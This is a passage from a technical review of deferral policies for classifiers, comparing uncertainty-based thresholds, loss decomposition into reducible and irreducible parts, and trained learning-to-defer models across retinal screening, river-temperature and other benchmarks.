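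A rerun should also use a stronger classifier. The Bayesian network misses 37% of the critical cases, while an ordinary softmax classifier in the RETFound study missed 22% on DDR and 11% on APTOS. The data differ, so these figures don't compare the networks directly. But a classifier that makes fewer mistakes leaves a different set of mistakes for the deferral policy to catch, so the best policy for a weak network may not be the best for one that a clinic would use.

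## Separating uncertainty a reviewer can resolve from uncertainty that remains

The counts of missed patients in the retinal comparison assume a doctor who makes no mistakes, but reviewing a photograph too blurred for anyone to read doesn't help. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example. A human can probably name an object that is clearly visible but unfamiliar to the model. If something blocks the view, a human can't name the object either, and someone should take a new picture.

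MaxProb can't distinguish these situations. A policy that did would reserve reviews for the cases where they help, but on most real datasets researchers have tried, such policies have done little better than simple scores.

### Keep, defer or abstain

*Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (Peale, Devic and colleagues, 2026) splits the expected loss of a prediction into two parts. The irreducible loss is the loss that would remain even if the prediction were based on the true class probabilities for that case. The reducible loss is the extra loss from using the classifier's prediction instead.

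Suppose the reviewer knows the true class probabilities and a review costs α. The clinic can also abstain at a cost of β, for example by taking a new photograph. The three actions then have these expected costs:

Keep: irreducible loss + reducible loss

Defer: irreducible loss + α

Abstain: β

The irreducible loss appears in the first two lines, so it cancels when the clinic compares them. Deferring is therefore better than keeping the prediction exactly when the reducible loss exceeds α. In that case, the clinic should defer if the irreducible loss is below β − α and otherwise abstain. When the reducible loss is below α, the clinic should keep the prediction if the total loss is below β and otherwise abstain.

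In the following example, a review adds 0.1 to the loss and abstaining adds 1. One photograph is blurred, and the other is sharp but shows a pattern that was rare in the training data.

| | Blurred photograph | Rare pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Reducible loss | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Cost of keeping | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Cost of deferring | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Cost of abstaining | 1.00 | 1.00 |
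| Best action | Keep | Defer |

Ranking by total uncertainty would defer the blurred photograph first, although a review would reduce the expected loss there by only 0.05, less than the 0.1 penalty for the review. If the penalty for abstaining were 0.25 instead of 1, the clinic should abstain on the blurred photograph and retake it, but still defer the one with the rare pattern.

### How much the reviewer can resolve

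Chow's rule ranks the blurred photograph first for review because it assumes a reviewer who is always right, so a review removes the irreducible loss too. Peale and colleagues instead assume a reviewer who is at least as good as the classifier on every case but can't resolve true ambiguity.

Many doctors fall between these two assumptions because they have information that the photograph lacks, such as the patient's record. If a doctor can remove a share s of the irreducible loss, a review removes the reducible loss plus s times the irreducible loss. This is 0.05 + 0.30s for the blurred photograph and 0.20 + 0.02s for the rare pattern. The doctor should therefore read the blurred photograph first if s is above about 0.54.

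A doctor can also do worse than Peale and colleagues' ideal reviewer, because doctors usually give a label rather than a set of probabilities. Suppose 70% of doctors would call a photograph diseased, and the clinic treats the opinion of another randomly chosen doctor as the truth. A model that predicts "diseased" is wrong 30% of the time. A doctor who reads the photograph is wrong 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), and a majority vote of three doctors is wrong 39% of the time. Deferring this photograph would therefore add errors, even if reviews were free.

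Peale and colleagues extend their result to such reviewers by treating each human opinion as a random draw from the true class probabilities. The doctor's expected loss follows from those probabilities, so the policy can still compare expected losses. The extension doesn't cover doctors who have extra information or who share a systematic error. For those doctors, the clinic needs data on their accuracy, as in the rule derived earlier.

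### Estimating the two parts from repeated labels

Ordinary calibration can't separate reducible from irreducible loss. Suppose a classifier gives each of 1,000 photographs a disease probability of 0.5, and half are labeled "diseased". The total Brier loss is 0.5. If doctors split evenly on every photograph, all of that loss is irreducible. If they all agree on each photograph and find disease in half of them, all of it is reducible. One label per photograph can't distinguish these cases. With two independent labels per photograph, the doctors disagree on about half of the photographs in the first case and on none in the second.

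The method therefore needs a calibration set, separate from the classifier's training data, with several labels for each case. The training data can have just one label per case. Peale and colleagues sort the calibration cases into bins by predicted class and ten levels of confidence. In each bin, they average each case's labels to estimate its true class probabilities, then compute the bin's average reducible and irreducible loss. A new case gets the action with the lowest expected cost for its bin. The stored labels and predictions don't depend on the costs, so a clinic can change the cost of a review, or even the loss function, without retraining.

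Having few labels per case biases the estimates. If doctors would split evenly on a photograph, two labels will agree half the time, and the photograph will then seem to have no irreducible loss. Under Brier loss with n labels per case, the estimated irreducible loss averages (n − 1)/n of its true value. With five labels, the estimate is 20% too low on average, and the estimate of reducible loss is too high by the same absolute amount. Peale and colleagues recommend a correction for small numbers of labels but don't use it in their experiments.

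Coarse bins can also increase the total loss, because every case in a bin gets the same decision. Suppose half the cases in a bin have a reducible loss of 0.4, the rest have none, and each review counts as a loss of 0.2. Keeping or deferring the whole bin adds an average of 0.2 per case to the irreducible loss, while deferring only the first half would add 0.1. Peale and colleagues prove that when the only choices are keeping and deferring, making one decision per bin adds at most half the average absolute deviation of the reducible loss from its mean, which is 0.1 in this example. They suggest also using other features, such as a measure of blur, to define the bins.

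### Where total uncertainty did as well

Peale and colleagues tested splitting the loss on artificial two-class data in which the amount of noise varied across inputs, using 5,000 calibration cases with 100 labels each. Their policy reduced the loss much faster than one that ranked cases by total uncertainty, even though the classifier's probabilities were well calibrated.

They then tested on three real datasets with repeated human labels. CIFAR-10H has at least 47 labels for each image in the CIFAR-10 test set. SNLI has five labels for each pair of sentences, marking whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. ChaosNLI has similar pairs, with 100 labels for each. In these tests, the distribution of human labels was used in place of a human reviewer.

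With the classifiers as trained, the new policy did significantly better than ranking by total uncertainty. After Peale and colleagues recalibrated the classifiers on the same bins, most of the difference disappeared. They conclude that the gain came mainly from correcting poor calibration, not from separating the two kinds of loss. In these datasets, bins with high total loss also tended to have high reducible loss, so both policies sent similar cases to the reviewer.

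Separating reducible from irreducible loss isn't guaranteed to help even when irreducible loss varies widely. In another artificial example, some inputs had labels that varied too quickly for the classifier to learn. It gave them probabilities near 0.5, where total uncertainty is highest, so ranking by total uncertainty already sent the cases with the most reducible loss to review first.

As an alternative, Peale and colleagues trained a set of decision trees to predict the reducible loss directly from the input and the classifier's output. When the loss stayed the same, these trees matched or beat the bins on some datasets. On SNLI, the trees got worse when the loss changed after training, while the bins continued to work.

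The clearest practical gain came from adding abstention as a third action. On SNLI, with a review cost of 0.05, the policy that could keep, defer or abstain had a lower total cost than policies that could only keep or defer, or only keep or abstain. A clinic that can retake a photograph therefore has a better reason to estimate irreducible loss than one that can only keep or defer predictions.

### The regret task

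Regret, or reducible loss, is the part of a prediction's expected loss that the best possible predictor would avoid. The goal in the regret task is to minimise the average regret on the cases the classifier keeps. The regret-coverage curve plots this average against coverage, as the risk-coverage curve does for the full loss. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that this task tests epistemic uncertainty more directly than the usual tests do, because mutual information and the variance between samples are estimates of regret.

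Regret depends on the loss. Suppose an image has a true probability of 0.9 of being a cat, and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.55. The regret is 0.29 under log loss and 0.245 under Brier loss. Under zero-one loss it is zero, because the model still chooses the best label.

Minimising risk and minimising regret can require different decisions. Paplhám and colleagues compare two images under log loss. The first is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and the model gives exactly those probabilities. Its expected loss is 0.69, none of it regret. The second is certainly a cat, but the model gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55. Its expected loss is 0.60, all of it regret. A policy that minimises risk defers the first image before the second, and a policy that minimises regret does the opposite.

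A clinic may want to limit both risk and regret while keeping as many cases as possible. The team proves that, apart from ties, the best policy then always thresholds a weighted sum:

Score = (1 − λ) × aleatoric uncertainty + λ × epistemic uncertainty, with λ between ½ and 1

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty here are the true values, not a model's estimates. The proof replaces each limit with a penalty, u per unit of risk and v per unit of regret. Risk is the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and regret is the epistemic part alone, so the penalty for keeping a case is u × aleatoric + (u + v) × epistemic. Epistemic uncertainty therefore always has at least as much weight as aleatoric uncertainty. Rescaling the weights to sum to one gives epistemic uncertainty a weight of λ = (u + v)/(2u + v).

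λ is ½ if only risk matters and 1 if only regret matters. At ½, the score ranks cases by total uncertainty, consistent with the loss-matching result. The order of the two cat images reverses at λ = 0.54, so giving regret 16% as much weight as risk is enough to put the second image first.

The same weighted sum also applies when the doctor can resolve part of the ambiguity. If a review removes a share s of the irreducible loss, ranking cases by the benefit of review gives the same order as ranking them by the weighted sum with λ = 1/(1 + s). For a doctor who can remove half of that loss, λ = ⅔.

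### Fourteen methods on repeated labels

Paplhám and colleagues tested fourteen ways of estimating uncertainty on CIFAR-10H, on eight smaller image collections from the DCIC suite, and on APPA-REAL, a set of faces with several guesses of each person's age. They used the distribution of human labels as the true class probabilities. They ranked the cases by each method's estimate of epistemic uncertainty, then ranked the methods separately on risk and regret, using the normalised area under each curve, where 0 is perfect and 1 is random.

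The table shows how closely the two rankings of methods agreed. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated. Some networks were trained on one label per image and others on the full distribution of human labels.

| Dataset | Training labels | Regret as a share of risk | Correlation of risk and regret across images | Correlation of method rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
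| CIFAR-10H | One per image | 69% | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| APPA-REAL | Distribution | 35% | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Pig (DCIC) | Distribution | 34% | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Treeversity#6 (DCIC) | One per image | 59% | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Treeversity#6 (DCIC) | Distribution | 23% | 0.52 | 0.25 |

On most datasets, a method that does well on risk also does well on regret. Treeversity#6 is the main exception, but only for networks trained on the full distribution of labels. These networks learn which images are ambiguous, so a smaller part of their remaining loss is reducible. A clinic that trains on one label per photograph is more likely to find that risk and regret rank methods similarly.

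Even on the regret task, epistemic uncertainty estimates were often not the best score. On CIFAR-10H, total uncertainty did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty for all fourteen methods under both log loss and zero-one loss. The table gives the normalised area under the regret curve for four of these methods. SWAG draws networks from a distribution fitted to weights saved late in training.

| Method | Epistemic, log loss | Total, log loss | Epistemic, zero-one loss | MaxProb, zero-one loss |
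|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.093 | 0.092 |
| SWAG | 0.246 | 0.216 | 0.173 | 0.113 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.478 | 0.450 | 0.347 | 0.066 |
| Dropout, rate 0.1 | 0.540 | 0.501 | 0.868 | 0.100 |

For dropout under zero-one loss, the epistemic estimate was only slightly better than a random ranking, while MaxProb was close to perfect. This is probably because the epistemic estimate is zero whenever every run predicts the same label, which leaves many images tied. So MaxProb can identify well where a better predictor would help, even though it doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

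The normalised area measures only how well a method ranks its own regret. The evidential network has the best normalised area under log loss but the worst ordinary area of the fourteen methods (0.81, compared with 0.11 for SWAG), because its probabilities are far from the human ones.

Other common tests of epistemic uncertainty are a poor guide to regret. The ensemble was the best method for detecting unfamiliar images similar to CIFAR-10 but ranked eighth on regret under log loss, while SWAG ranked eleventh on detection and second on regret. Across all methods, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.18. On the DCIC datasets, using standard scores such as entropy to choose which images to label for retraining nearly always yielded more useful images than choosing those with the highest true regret.

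Methods that estimate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately could, in principle, give each the right weight for any mix of risk and regret. Paplhám and colleagues measured how far each method fell short of the best possible policies, on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is random. On the Pig and Treeversity#6 datasets, where risk and regret differ, the best weighted sum of the two estimates closed a median of only 4% and 9% more of the gap than the best single estimate across methods, leaving gaps of 0.40 and 0.28. The team chose the weights on the test data, so a clinic would probably gain even less.

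These results depend on using human disagreement as the measure of irreducible uncertainty. People may disagree about a small, blurred image when a sharper one would settle the question, and they may all agree on a wrong answer. The experiments also used one network design per dataset and only three to five training runs per method.

### Whether the estimates are separate at all

Separate estimates may help so little because they measure nearly the same thing. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared the usual estimates of epistemic uncertainty (mutual information) and aleatoric uncertainty (the average entropy of the samples). On ImageNet, their rank correlation was at least 0.78 for all twelve methods that produce a distribution over class probabilities. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. The researchers concluded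 that the estimates hardly capture different kinds of uncertainty.

They accept that some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are under-represented in ImageNet and a model's epistemic uncertainty about them is therefore also higher. By comparing disagreement among human annotators with the models' epistemic estimates, they put this unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the uncertainty of an ordinary network and a score that measures how far an image lies from the training data. But the distance score doesn't separate correct from incorrect predictions on ordinary ImageNet images, so it would be of little use for deciding which ones to defer.

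de Jong and colleagues reply that correlation is the wrong test. If the true uncertainties are correlated in a dataset, accurate estimates must be correlated too. The dispute then turns on how strongly the true values are correlated. Paplhám and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 on CIFAR-10H under log loss, so much of the correlation between estimates on CIFAR-10 may be genuine. Under zero-one loss it was only 0.22, because the regret is zero for most images. The limit of 0.45 for ImageNet is less direct evidence, since it relies on the models' own epistemic estimates, and errors in these could lower the correlation.

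De Jong and colleagues propose two conditions instead. Each estimate should track its own kind of uncertainty, and it should not respond to the other kind except where the two are truly correlated. The first condition alone isn't enough, because total uncertainty rises with both kinds and would therefore meet it as an estimate of either. They tested the conditions by changing one kind of uncertainty at a time. Varying the amount of training data from 1% to 100% should change only the epistemic estimate, and randomly swapping labels should change only the aleatoric one.

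No method met every condition. On CIFAR-10, the aleatoric estimate rose as the amount of training data grew, although the noise in the data stayed the same. Mutual information did better, staying fairly steady as label noise increased. An ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet met both conditions for epistemic uncertainty but failed the second for aleatoric uncertainty. This failure matters more for abstaining than for deferring, since the choice between keeping and deferring depends only on the reducible loss.

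Toure and Stephens ran a similar test with label noise. They replaced 10% to 50% of the training labels at random and divided the percentage change in the epistemic estimate by the percentage change in the aleatoric estimate. If the aleatoric estimate rises by 50% and the epistemic estimate by 10%, the ratio is 0.2. A ratio of 0 means the noise leaves the epistemic estimate unchanged. They treat values above 0.3 as a serious failure. The table gives the range of absolute ratios over the five noise levels for one type of Bayesian network.

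| Training | Data | Mutual information | Sum of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) | 0.005–0.023 | 0.002–0.005 |
| Whole network | CIFAR-10 | 0.009–0.040 | 0.004–0.047 |
| Last part only, on a frozen network | CIFAR-10 | 0.74–1.83 | 0.76–1.97 |

Toure and Stephens could separate the two kinds of uncertainty when they trained the whole network on the noisy data, but not when they trained only a Bayesian last part on top of a frozen, pretrained network. They suggest that the high correlations reported by Mucsányi and colleagues, who started from pretrained networks on ImageNet, may be due to the training as much as to the formulas.

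The training method is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Paplhám and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks from scratch and still found correlations between the two estimates of 0.77 for an ensemble and 0.81 to 0.89 for dropout. Toure and Stephens also changed the network, from a small one trained in full to a larger frozen one, so its size or design could explain part of the difference. Their ratio is also calculated from averages over a whole test set, whereas deferral depends on how a score ranks individual cases.

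The result for frozen networks is still a warning for clinics that add a Bayesian last layer to a trained model. The RETFound network discussed earlier has such a layer, and deferring by mutual information left more missed cases than deferring by MaxProb. Poor separation of the two kinds of uncertainty may be one reason.

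## Choosing between a score threshold and a trained deferral model

Most of the policies compared so far rank cases by a score computed from the classifier's output and defer those above a threshold. Engineers can instead train a deferral model on past cases for which they have both the true label and a person's decision. Such a model can learn patterns that no uncertainty score reflects, such as doctors being worse than the classifier at diagnosing one type of tumour. These patterns are useful only if they still hold when the cases, the cameras or the doctors change.

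### Training a "defer" class

The most direct method adds a "defer" output to the classifier. A network that sorts photographs into healthy and diseased then has three softmax outputs. If "defer" is the largest, the photograph goes to a doctor.

Training can't minimise the clinic's number of mistakes directly. A slight change in the network's weights usually leaves that number the same, so it gives no hint of which way to adjust them. Engineers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the number of mistakes. Let q(k) be the output for class k, and let r be 1 if the doctor labelled the training photograph correctly and 0 otherwise. For a photograph whose true class is y, Mozannar and Sontag's loss is:

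Loss = −ln q(y) − r × ln q(defer)

The first term falls as the output for the true class rises. The second falls as the "defer" output rises, but only for photographs that the doctor got right.

Among photographs of one kind, let p(k) be the share that belong to class k and h the share that the doctor gets right. The average loss on these photographs is lowest when q(k) = p(k)/(1 + h) and q(defer) = h/(1 + h). "Defer" is the largest output exactly when h exceeds the highest class probability, which is the optimal rule derived earlier for free reviews. With class probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and a doctor who is right 90% of the time, the outputs are 0.32, 0.21 and 0.47, so the doctor reads the photograph. If the doctor is right only 50% of the time, the outputs are 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33, so the classifier's label is used.

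This loss is consistent, which means the policy's expected cost approaches the lowest possible cost as the average loss approaches its minimum. The guarantee assumes plenty of training data and a network flexible enough to produce the right outputs for every kind of photograph. It doesn't establish how much data is enough, and it applies only to photographs from the same source as the training data.

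The "defer" output can also give impossible estimates of the doctor's accuracy. At the minimum of the loss, the doctor's accuracy h equals q(defer)/(1 − q(defer)), but if training stops before reaching that minimum and q(defer) is 0.6, the implied accuracy is 150%. In *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022) extended the loss to several experts and also derived a one-against-the-rest version, which has a separate yes-or-no output for each class and each expert, so every estimated accuracy lies between 0 and 100%.

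### Fitting a deferral model to a finished classifier

Retraining a large network to add a deferral class can be too expensive. Engineers can instead leave the classifier unchanged and fit a small second model to decide when to defer, as Jitkrittum and colleagues did for cascades. One version predicts a target that is 1 if only the classifier was right, −1 if only the doctor was right, and 0 otherwise. The target's average over similar cases is the classifier's accuracy minus the doctor's. If a clinic counts each review as equivalent to 0.1 errors, it should defer a case when the predicted target is below −0.1.

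Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, turn this comparison into a classification problem. Each training case appears twice, once labelled "classifier" and once labelled "expert". Each copy has the weight exp(−loss/γ), where the loss is for whichever of the two the label names, and γ controls how much a mistake lowers the weight. If the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a mistake, and γ = 0.5, the weights are 1 and 0.135. The second model then estimates the probability that a copy is labelled "classifier".

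Suppose the classifier is right on 60% of one kind of case and the expert on 90%. The average weights are 0.65 and 0.91, so the estimated probability of "classifier" is 0.65/(0.65 + 0.91), or 0.42. Cases with the lowest probabilities go to the expert first, and the clinic can change the deferral rate without retraining by moving the threshold.

However, this ranking isn't optimal at every deferral rate. Suppose the classifier is right on 20% of another kind of case and the expert on 50%. The estimated probability is 0.35, so these cases are deferred first, even though deferring either kind removes 0.3 expected errors per case. For plain errors and a non-zero review cost, Soen and colleagues prove consistency using different values of γ for the classifier and the expert, chosen to suit that cost. They note that consistency results in this field typically hold for only one cost at a time.

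### Human decisions as training data

The methods differ most in the data they require.

| Policy | Data needed besides the classifier | If the cost of a review changes | If the reviewers change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on a score | True labels for a held-out set | Move the threshold | Move the threshold |
| Model of the classifier's errors | True labels for a larger held-out set | Move the threshold | Move the threshold |
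| Separate deferral model | True labels and human decisions on the same cases | Usually move the threshold | Collect decisions and refit |
| "Defer" class | True labels and human decisions on the training cases | Retrain the network | Collect decisions and retrain |

Few datasets include several people's decisions on the same cases. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) criticises learning to defer for requiring a prediction from every human decision-maker on every case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) tested its method on nine synthetic fraud analysts because it had no sizeable dataset with several human predictions per case. The one-against-the-rest approach eases the problem because engineers can train each expert's output separately, using only the cases that expert has seen.

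Estimating even one doctor's accuracy takes many cases. Suppose the doctor is right on 90% of a certain type of photograph and the classifier on 85%, and their errors are independent. With 100 photographs of that type, the standard error of the measured difference is 4.7 percentage points, about as large as the 5-point difference. Halving the standard error takes about 400 photographs. A clinic that wants a deferral model to distinguish ten types of photograph may therefore need thousands of recorded decisions.

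The data used to train a deferral model also become outdated. If a clinic hires new doctors, its records may describe strengths and weaknesses that its current staff don't share. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) points out that trained deferral is closely tied to the experts in the training data, and proposes an alternative that needs no training.

### Glaucoma screening

*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) is one of the few direct comparisons. It tested two trained deferral methods and five uncertainty scores on 101,442 photographs of the retina. The task was to detect glaucoma, which damages the nerve fibres of the eye and appears in about 3% of the photographs. All the methods used the same network design, ResNet-50. One score came from the ordinary softmax output. Each of the other four was the variance across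 ten samples from an ensemble, SWAG, dropout or a Bayesian network.

The main measure was balanced accuracy on the kept photographs, which is the average of the accuracies on healthy eyes and on eyes with glaucoma. It rose steadily with the deferral rate for the softmax score, SWAG and the Bayesian network, but fell steadily for dropout. For the two trained methods, it rose at first, then began to fall at a deferral rate of about 15% for one and about 40% for the other.

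The deferral rate was also hard to adjust with the trained methods. Wundram and Baumgartner trained ten networks per method with different cost settings to cover the range of deferral rates, but slight changes in the setting produced very different rates. Some of the uncertainty scores had a similar problem. The Bayesian network's values were so small and close together that a tiny change in the threshold could cause many more photographs to be deferred.

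Neither trained method used doctors' decisions. One used the loss given above with r replaced by a fixed number β. By the same derivation, the best policy under that loss defers a photograph when its highest class probability is below β, which is a MaxProb threshold of 1 − β. The study therefore compares ways of predicting the classifier's errors, and doesn't test whether training on doctors' decisions helps. The deferral rule may also explain the sensitivity to cost settings, because if most photographs have a top probability close to 1, a small change in β moves many of them across the threshold.

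Wundram and Baumgartner also found that the method with the fixed β mostly deferred photographs with glaucoma, whether or not the network would have labelled them correctly. They call this an unwanted shortcut. But without deferral, the network mislabelled 56% of the eyes with glaucoma and only 2% of the healthy ones, so it is sensible to send eyes with glaucoma to a doctor first. Balanced accuracy can penalise this policy because deferring diseased cases that the network would have labelled correctly shrinks the divisor, as it does for the critical false negative rate. The test set contains only about 300 eyes with glaucoma, so at high deferral rates half of balanced accuracy may depend on a few dozen photographs. Counting the missed patients would show whether the shortcut does any harm.

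### River temperatures

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, measured costs instead of accuracy. Their classifier uses weather and river flow to predict whether the Columbia River is above 18°C, which is dangerous for salmon. They set illustrative costs of 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. The reviewer in the main test is simulated and always right.

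| Policy | Average cost per day |
|---|---|
| Chow's rule on the classifier's probabilities | 0.416 |
| Separate model of the classifier's errors | 0.567 |
| No reviews, with a cost-sensitive cut-off | 0.596 |
| Review every day | 1.000 |
| Trained deferral, "defer" class | 1.048 |
| Trained deferral, one-against-the-rest | 1.310 |

Both trained deferral policies did worse than reviewing every day. They had only 707 training cases, with simulated experts who were right 90% of the time. The class outputs stayed fixed while a small network learned the "defer" output. The poor results may therefore reflect the small dataset more than the loss functions.

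The error model ranked the classifier's mistakes slightly better than confidence did (AUROC 0.889 against 0.869), but it had a higher cost than Chow's rule. With these costs, a day labeled safe needs a review if its risk of error is above 1%. The error model's training data contained about 98 errors, too few to estimate such small risks well. It reviewed 44% of the days, while Chow's rule reviewed 31%, and the extra reviews account for 0.13 of the 0.15 difference in cost. The rest of the difference is uncertain because a single missed warm day among the 1,208 test days adds 0.083 to the cost.

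A learned error model helps more when the classifier's confidence is misleading. For a deliberately overconfident classifier, it reduced the cost from 1.478 to 0.566. Across 12 other classifiers, it beat Chow's rule on six, but so did a simpler correction that used only the confidence and the predicted class. The average difference between the two was too small to distinguish from noise. Most of the benefit seems to come from recalibrating the confidence for each class, which requires no human decisions or posterior samples.

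### When the data change

Wundram and Baumgartner then added blur or noise to the test photographs. Blur made little difference, but under noise only SWAG and the Bayesian network still worked as expected. One trained method preferred to defer correctly classified photographs over misclassified ones at every deferral rate. With the other, lowering the penalty for deferring sometimes made it defer fewer photographs. On real photographs from an unfamiliar camera, every classifier performed too badly for a meaningful comparison of deferral policies.

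A confidence threshold can also fail, because it doesn't defer wrong predictions that the model makes with high confidence. A different paper titled *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested image models for satellite data under changes such as clouds and motion blur. On average, 9.9% of the test images got a wrong label with high confidence, even though the change had strongly altered the model's internal features.

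There is also evidence that trained deferral can be more robust to change than a threshold. *CLOSER* (2026) studies robots that search for an object and must decide whether they have seen enough of a candidate to accept or reject it. It compares a fixed confidence threshold with a model trained to answer "uncertain" as well as accept or reject. The table shows how often each method deferred when there was too little evidence.

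| Test scenes | Fixed threshold | Trained "uncertain" answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the training scenes | 81.4% | 84.6% |
| Another collection | 63.7% | 82.1% |
| Difficult rendered scenes | 46.8% | 79.2% |

The training examples probably explain much of this difference. A model trained on examples of insufficient evidence learns what an obstructed or distant view looks like, and such views may look similar in any building. The trained glaucoma methods had no examples of noisy photographs. Moving the threshold for each new collection might also have recovered some of the loss, but that requires labelled cases from the new scenes.

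Soen and colleagues' experiments support this explanation. They tested variants of the three settings from Jitkrittum and colleagues' work on cascades (random labels, rare classes and a specialist second network) on CIFAR-100 and two medical collections. The second network, usually the larger one, served as the expert. All the deferral methods performed similarly on clean data, but Soen and colleagues' own method came first or second on corrupted data.

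The confidence threshold did extremely badly when the expert specialized in some types of skin lesion, for the same reason as with the dog specialist in the cascades. A deferral model trained on the difference between the classifier's and the expert network's correctness did very well in that case, but failed on tissue images with a specialist, perhaps because it overfitted. A method that estimated the expert network's confidence and compared it with the classifier's was usually worse than the density-ratio method.

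The corruption affected only the two classifiers' training data. Soen and colleagues fitted the deferral models on clean held-out images similar to the test images, so these models had examples of the conditions in which they would be used. A clinic doesn't have such examples when a new camera arrives. The experiments show that a deferral model can compensate for known weaknesses in a classifier, but they don't test an unexpected change.

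Yu and colleagues applied their policies to ten other river stations without retraining. The classifier's error rate rose from 7% to between 34% and 83%. Chow's rule still sent only 8% to 36% of the days for review and never had the lowest cost. The trained deferral policies sent 68% to 81% for review, and the one-against-the-rest version had the lowest cost at two stations.

At the other eight stations, the cheapest policy was to send every day to the reviewer. This was because of a safeguard that Yu and colleagues call a support gate, which treats the classifier's label as no better than a coin toss if the input lies too far from the training data. The gate flagged every day at every station. Sending every case to reviewers is safe if they are accurate and have enough time, but it doesn't help to choose which cases to review. When Yu and colleagues fixed the number of reviews instead, no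 policy was always best.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A gate needs a score that separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, and measures of epistemic uncertainty do this better than MaxProb. For the first task, Toure and Stephens trained a Bayesian network on photographs of clothing and tested it on images of Japanese handwriting. The second task, described earlier, is to tell newborns from adults in intensive-care records. The table gives the AUROC for separating the two groups in each task, averaged over five training runs.

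| Score | Clothing or handwriting | Adults or newborns |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 0.665 | 0.688 |
| Summed variance | 0.710 | 0.778 |
| Mutual information | 0.724 | 0.802 |
| Sum of C over all classes | 0.735 | 0.815 |

The advantage over MaxProb is substantial, but the difference between mutual information and the sum of C is about as large as the variation between training runs. With an ensemble, the three epistemic scores were nearly equal on the newborns, at 0.750 to 0.753. An AUROC of 0.735 means that a randomly chosen clothing photograph scores as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen handwritten character about a quarter of the time. Toure and Stephens warn against reading the results as evidence that any of these scores is a reliable detector.

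In the *probly* benchmark, Hofman and colleagues separated far inputs, such as pictures of textures, from near inputs, which show objects similar to those in the ImageNet classes. The table's last column shows how well each method chooses which ImageNet predictions to keep, compared with the single network.

| Method | AUROC, near inputs | AUROC, far inputs | Choosing predictions to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
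| Single ordinary network | 0.777 | 0.779 | – |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.783 | 0.820 | Better |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 | Worse |
| Temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | Worse |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.748 | 0.778 | Better |
| Feature density (DDU) | 0.681 | 0.798 | Slightly better |

The Laplace approximation places a bell-shaped distribution around the weights of a trained network and draws samples from it. It detects inputs far from the training data as well as the ensemble does, but it is worse than the single network at deferral. The Bayesian network shows the reverse pattern. The gap between detection and deferral is even larger on CIFAR-10, where SubEnsemble was slightly better than the single network at choosing predictions but detected unfamiliar images no better than chance.

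The ensemble's advantage almost disappears on near inputs, which may be the more common problem in a clinic, since a new camera still produces photographs of retinas. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of predictive uncertainty, reports a similar result for blurred or otherwise corrupted familiar images. Even severely corrupted images had epistemic uncertainty very similar to that of the originals. Accuracy fell less on corrupted images than on entirely unfamiliar ones.

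### Why detection differs from deferral

An unfamiliar input is worth deferring only if a person is more likely than the classifier to get it right. Suppose 100 of a clinic's 1,000 photographs come from a new camera, and the doctor makes no mistakes. The classifier is wrong on 8% of the familiar photographs and 10% of the new ones, for a total of 82 errors. Using a perfect detector to defer all 100 new photographs would remove 10 errors, while deferring 100 photographs at random would remove about 8. If the classifier were wrong on 60% of the new photographs, using the same detector would remove 60 of 132 errors.

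The detector's AUROC is 1 in both cases, so the clinic can't use it to distinguish them. The clinic would need true labels for some of the new photographs. It would also need to measure the doctors' accuracy on them, because poor images may be as hard for doctors as for the classifier. If doctors were wrong on 55% of the new photographs, deferring all 100 would only reduce the number of errors from 60 to 55.

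Many detection tests use inputs for which every label the classifier could give is wrong, such as handwritten characters given to a classifier of clothing. These tests leave out cases where the classifier is right about an unfamiliar input. For example, it can correctly predict whether a newborn will survive even if it has never seen a similar patient.

Detectors also miss changes that leave the inputs looking the same. If a health service lowers the grade at which patients need treatment, the photographs don't change, but some of the old labels become wrong. Yu and colleagues note that their gate does not protect against such changes.

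### Switching between policies

Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* that no single deferral policy is enough in changing conditions. They propose using epistemic uncertainty to decide which policy handles each case. Pearson's thesis of the same title (2024) describes the design in detail.

For each class, the system estimates how common inputs like the new one were among that class's training examples. If the estimate is below a threshold for every class, the system treats the case as unfamiliar and sends it to the person with the best average record, within the limits on each person's workload. Otherwise, a trained one-vs-rest deferral model chooses between the classifier and the available people.

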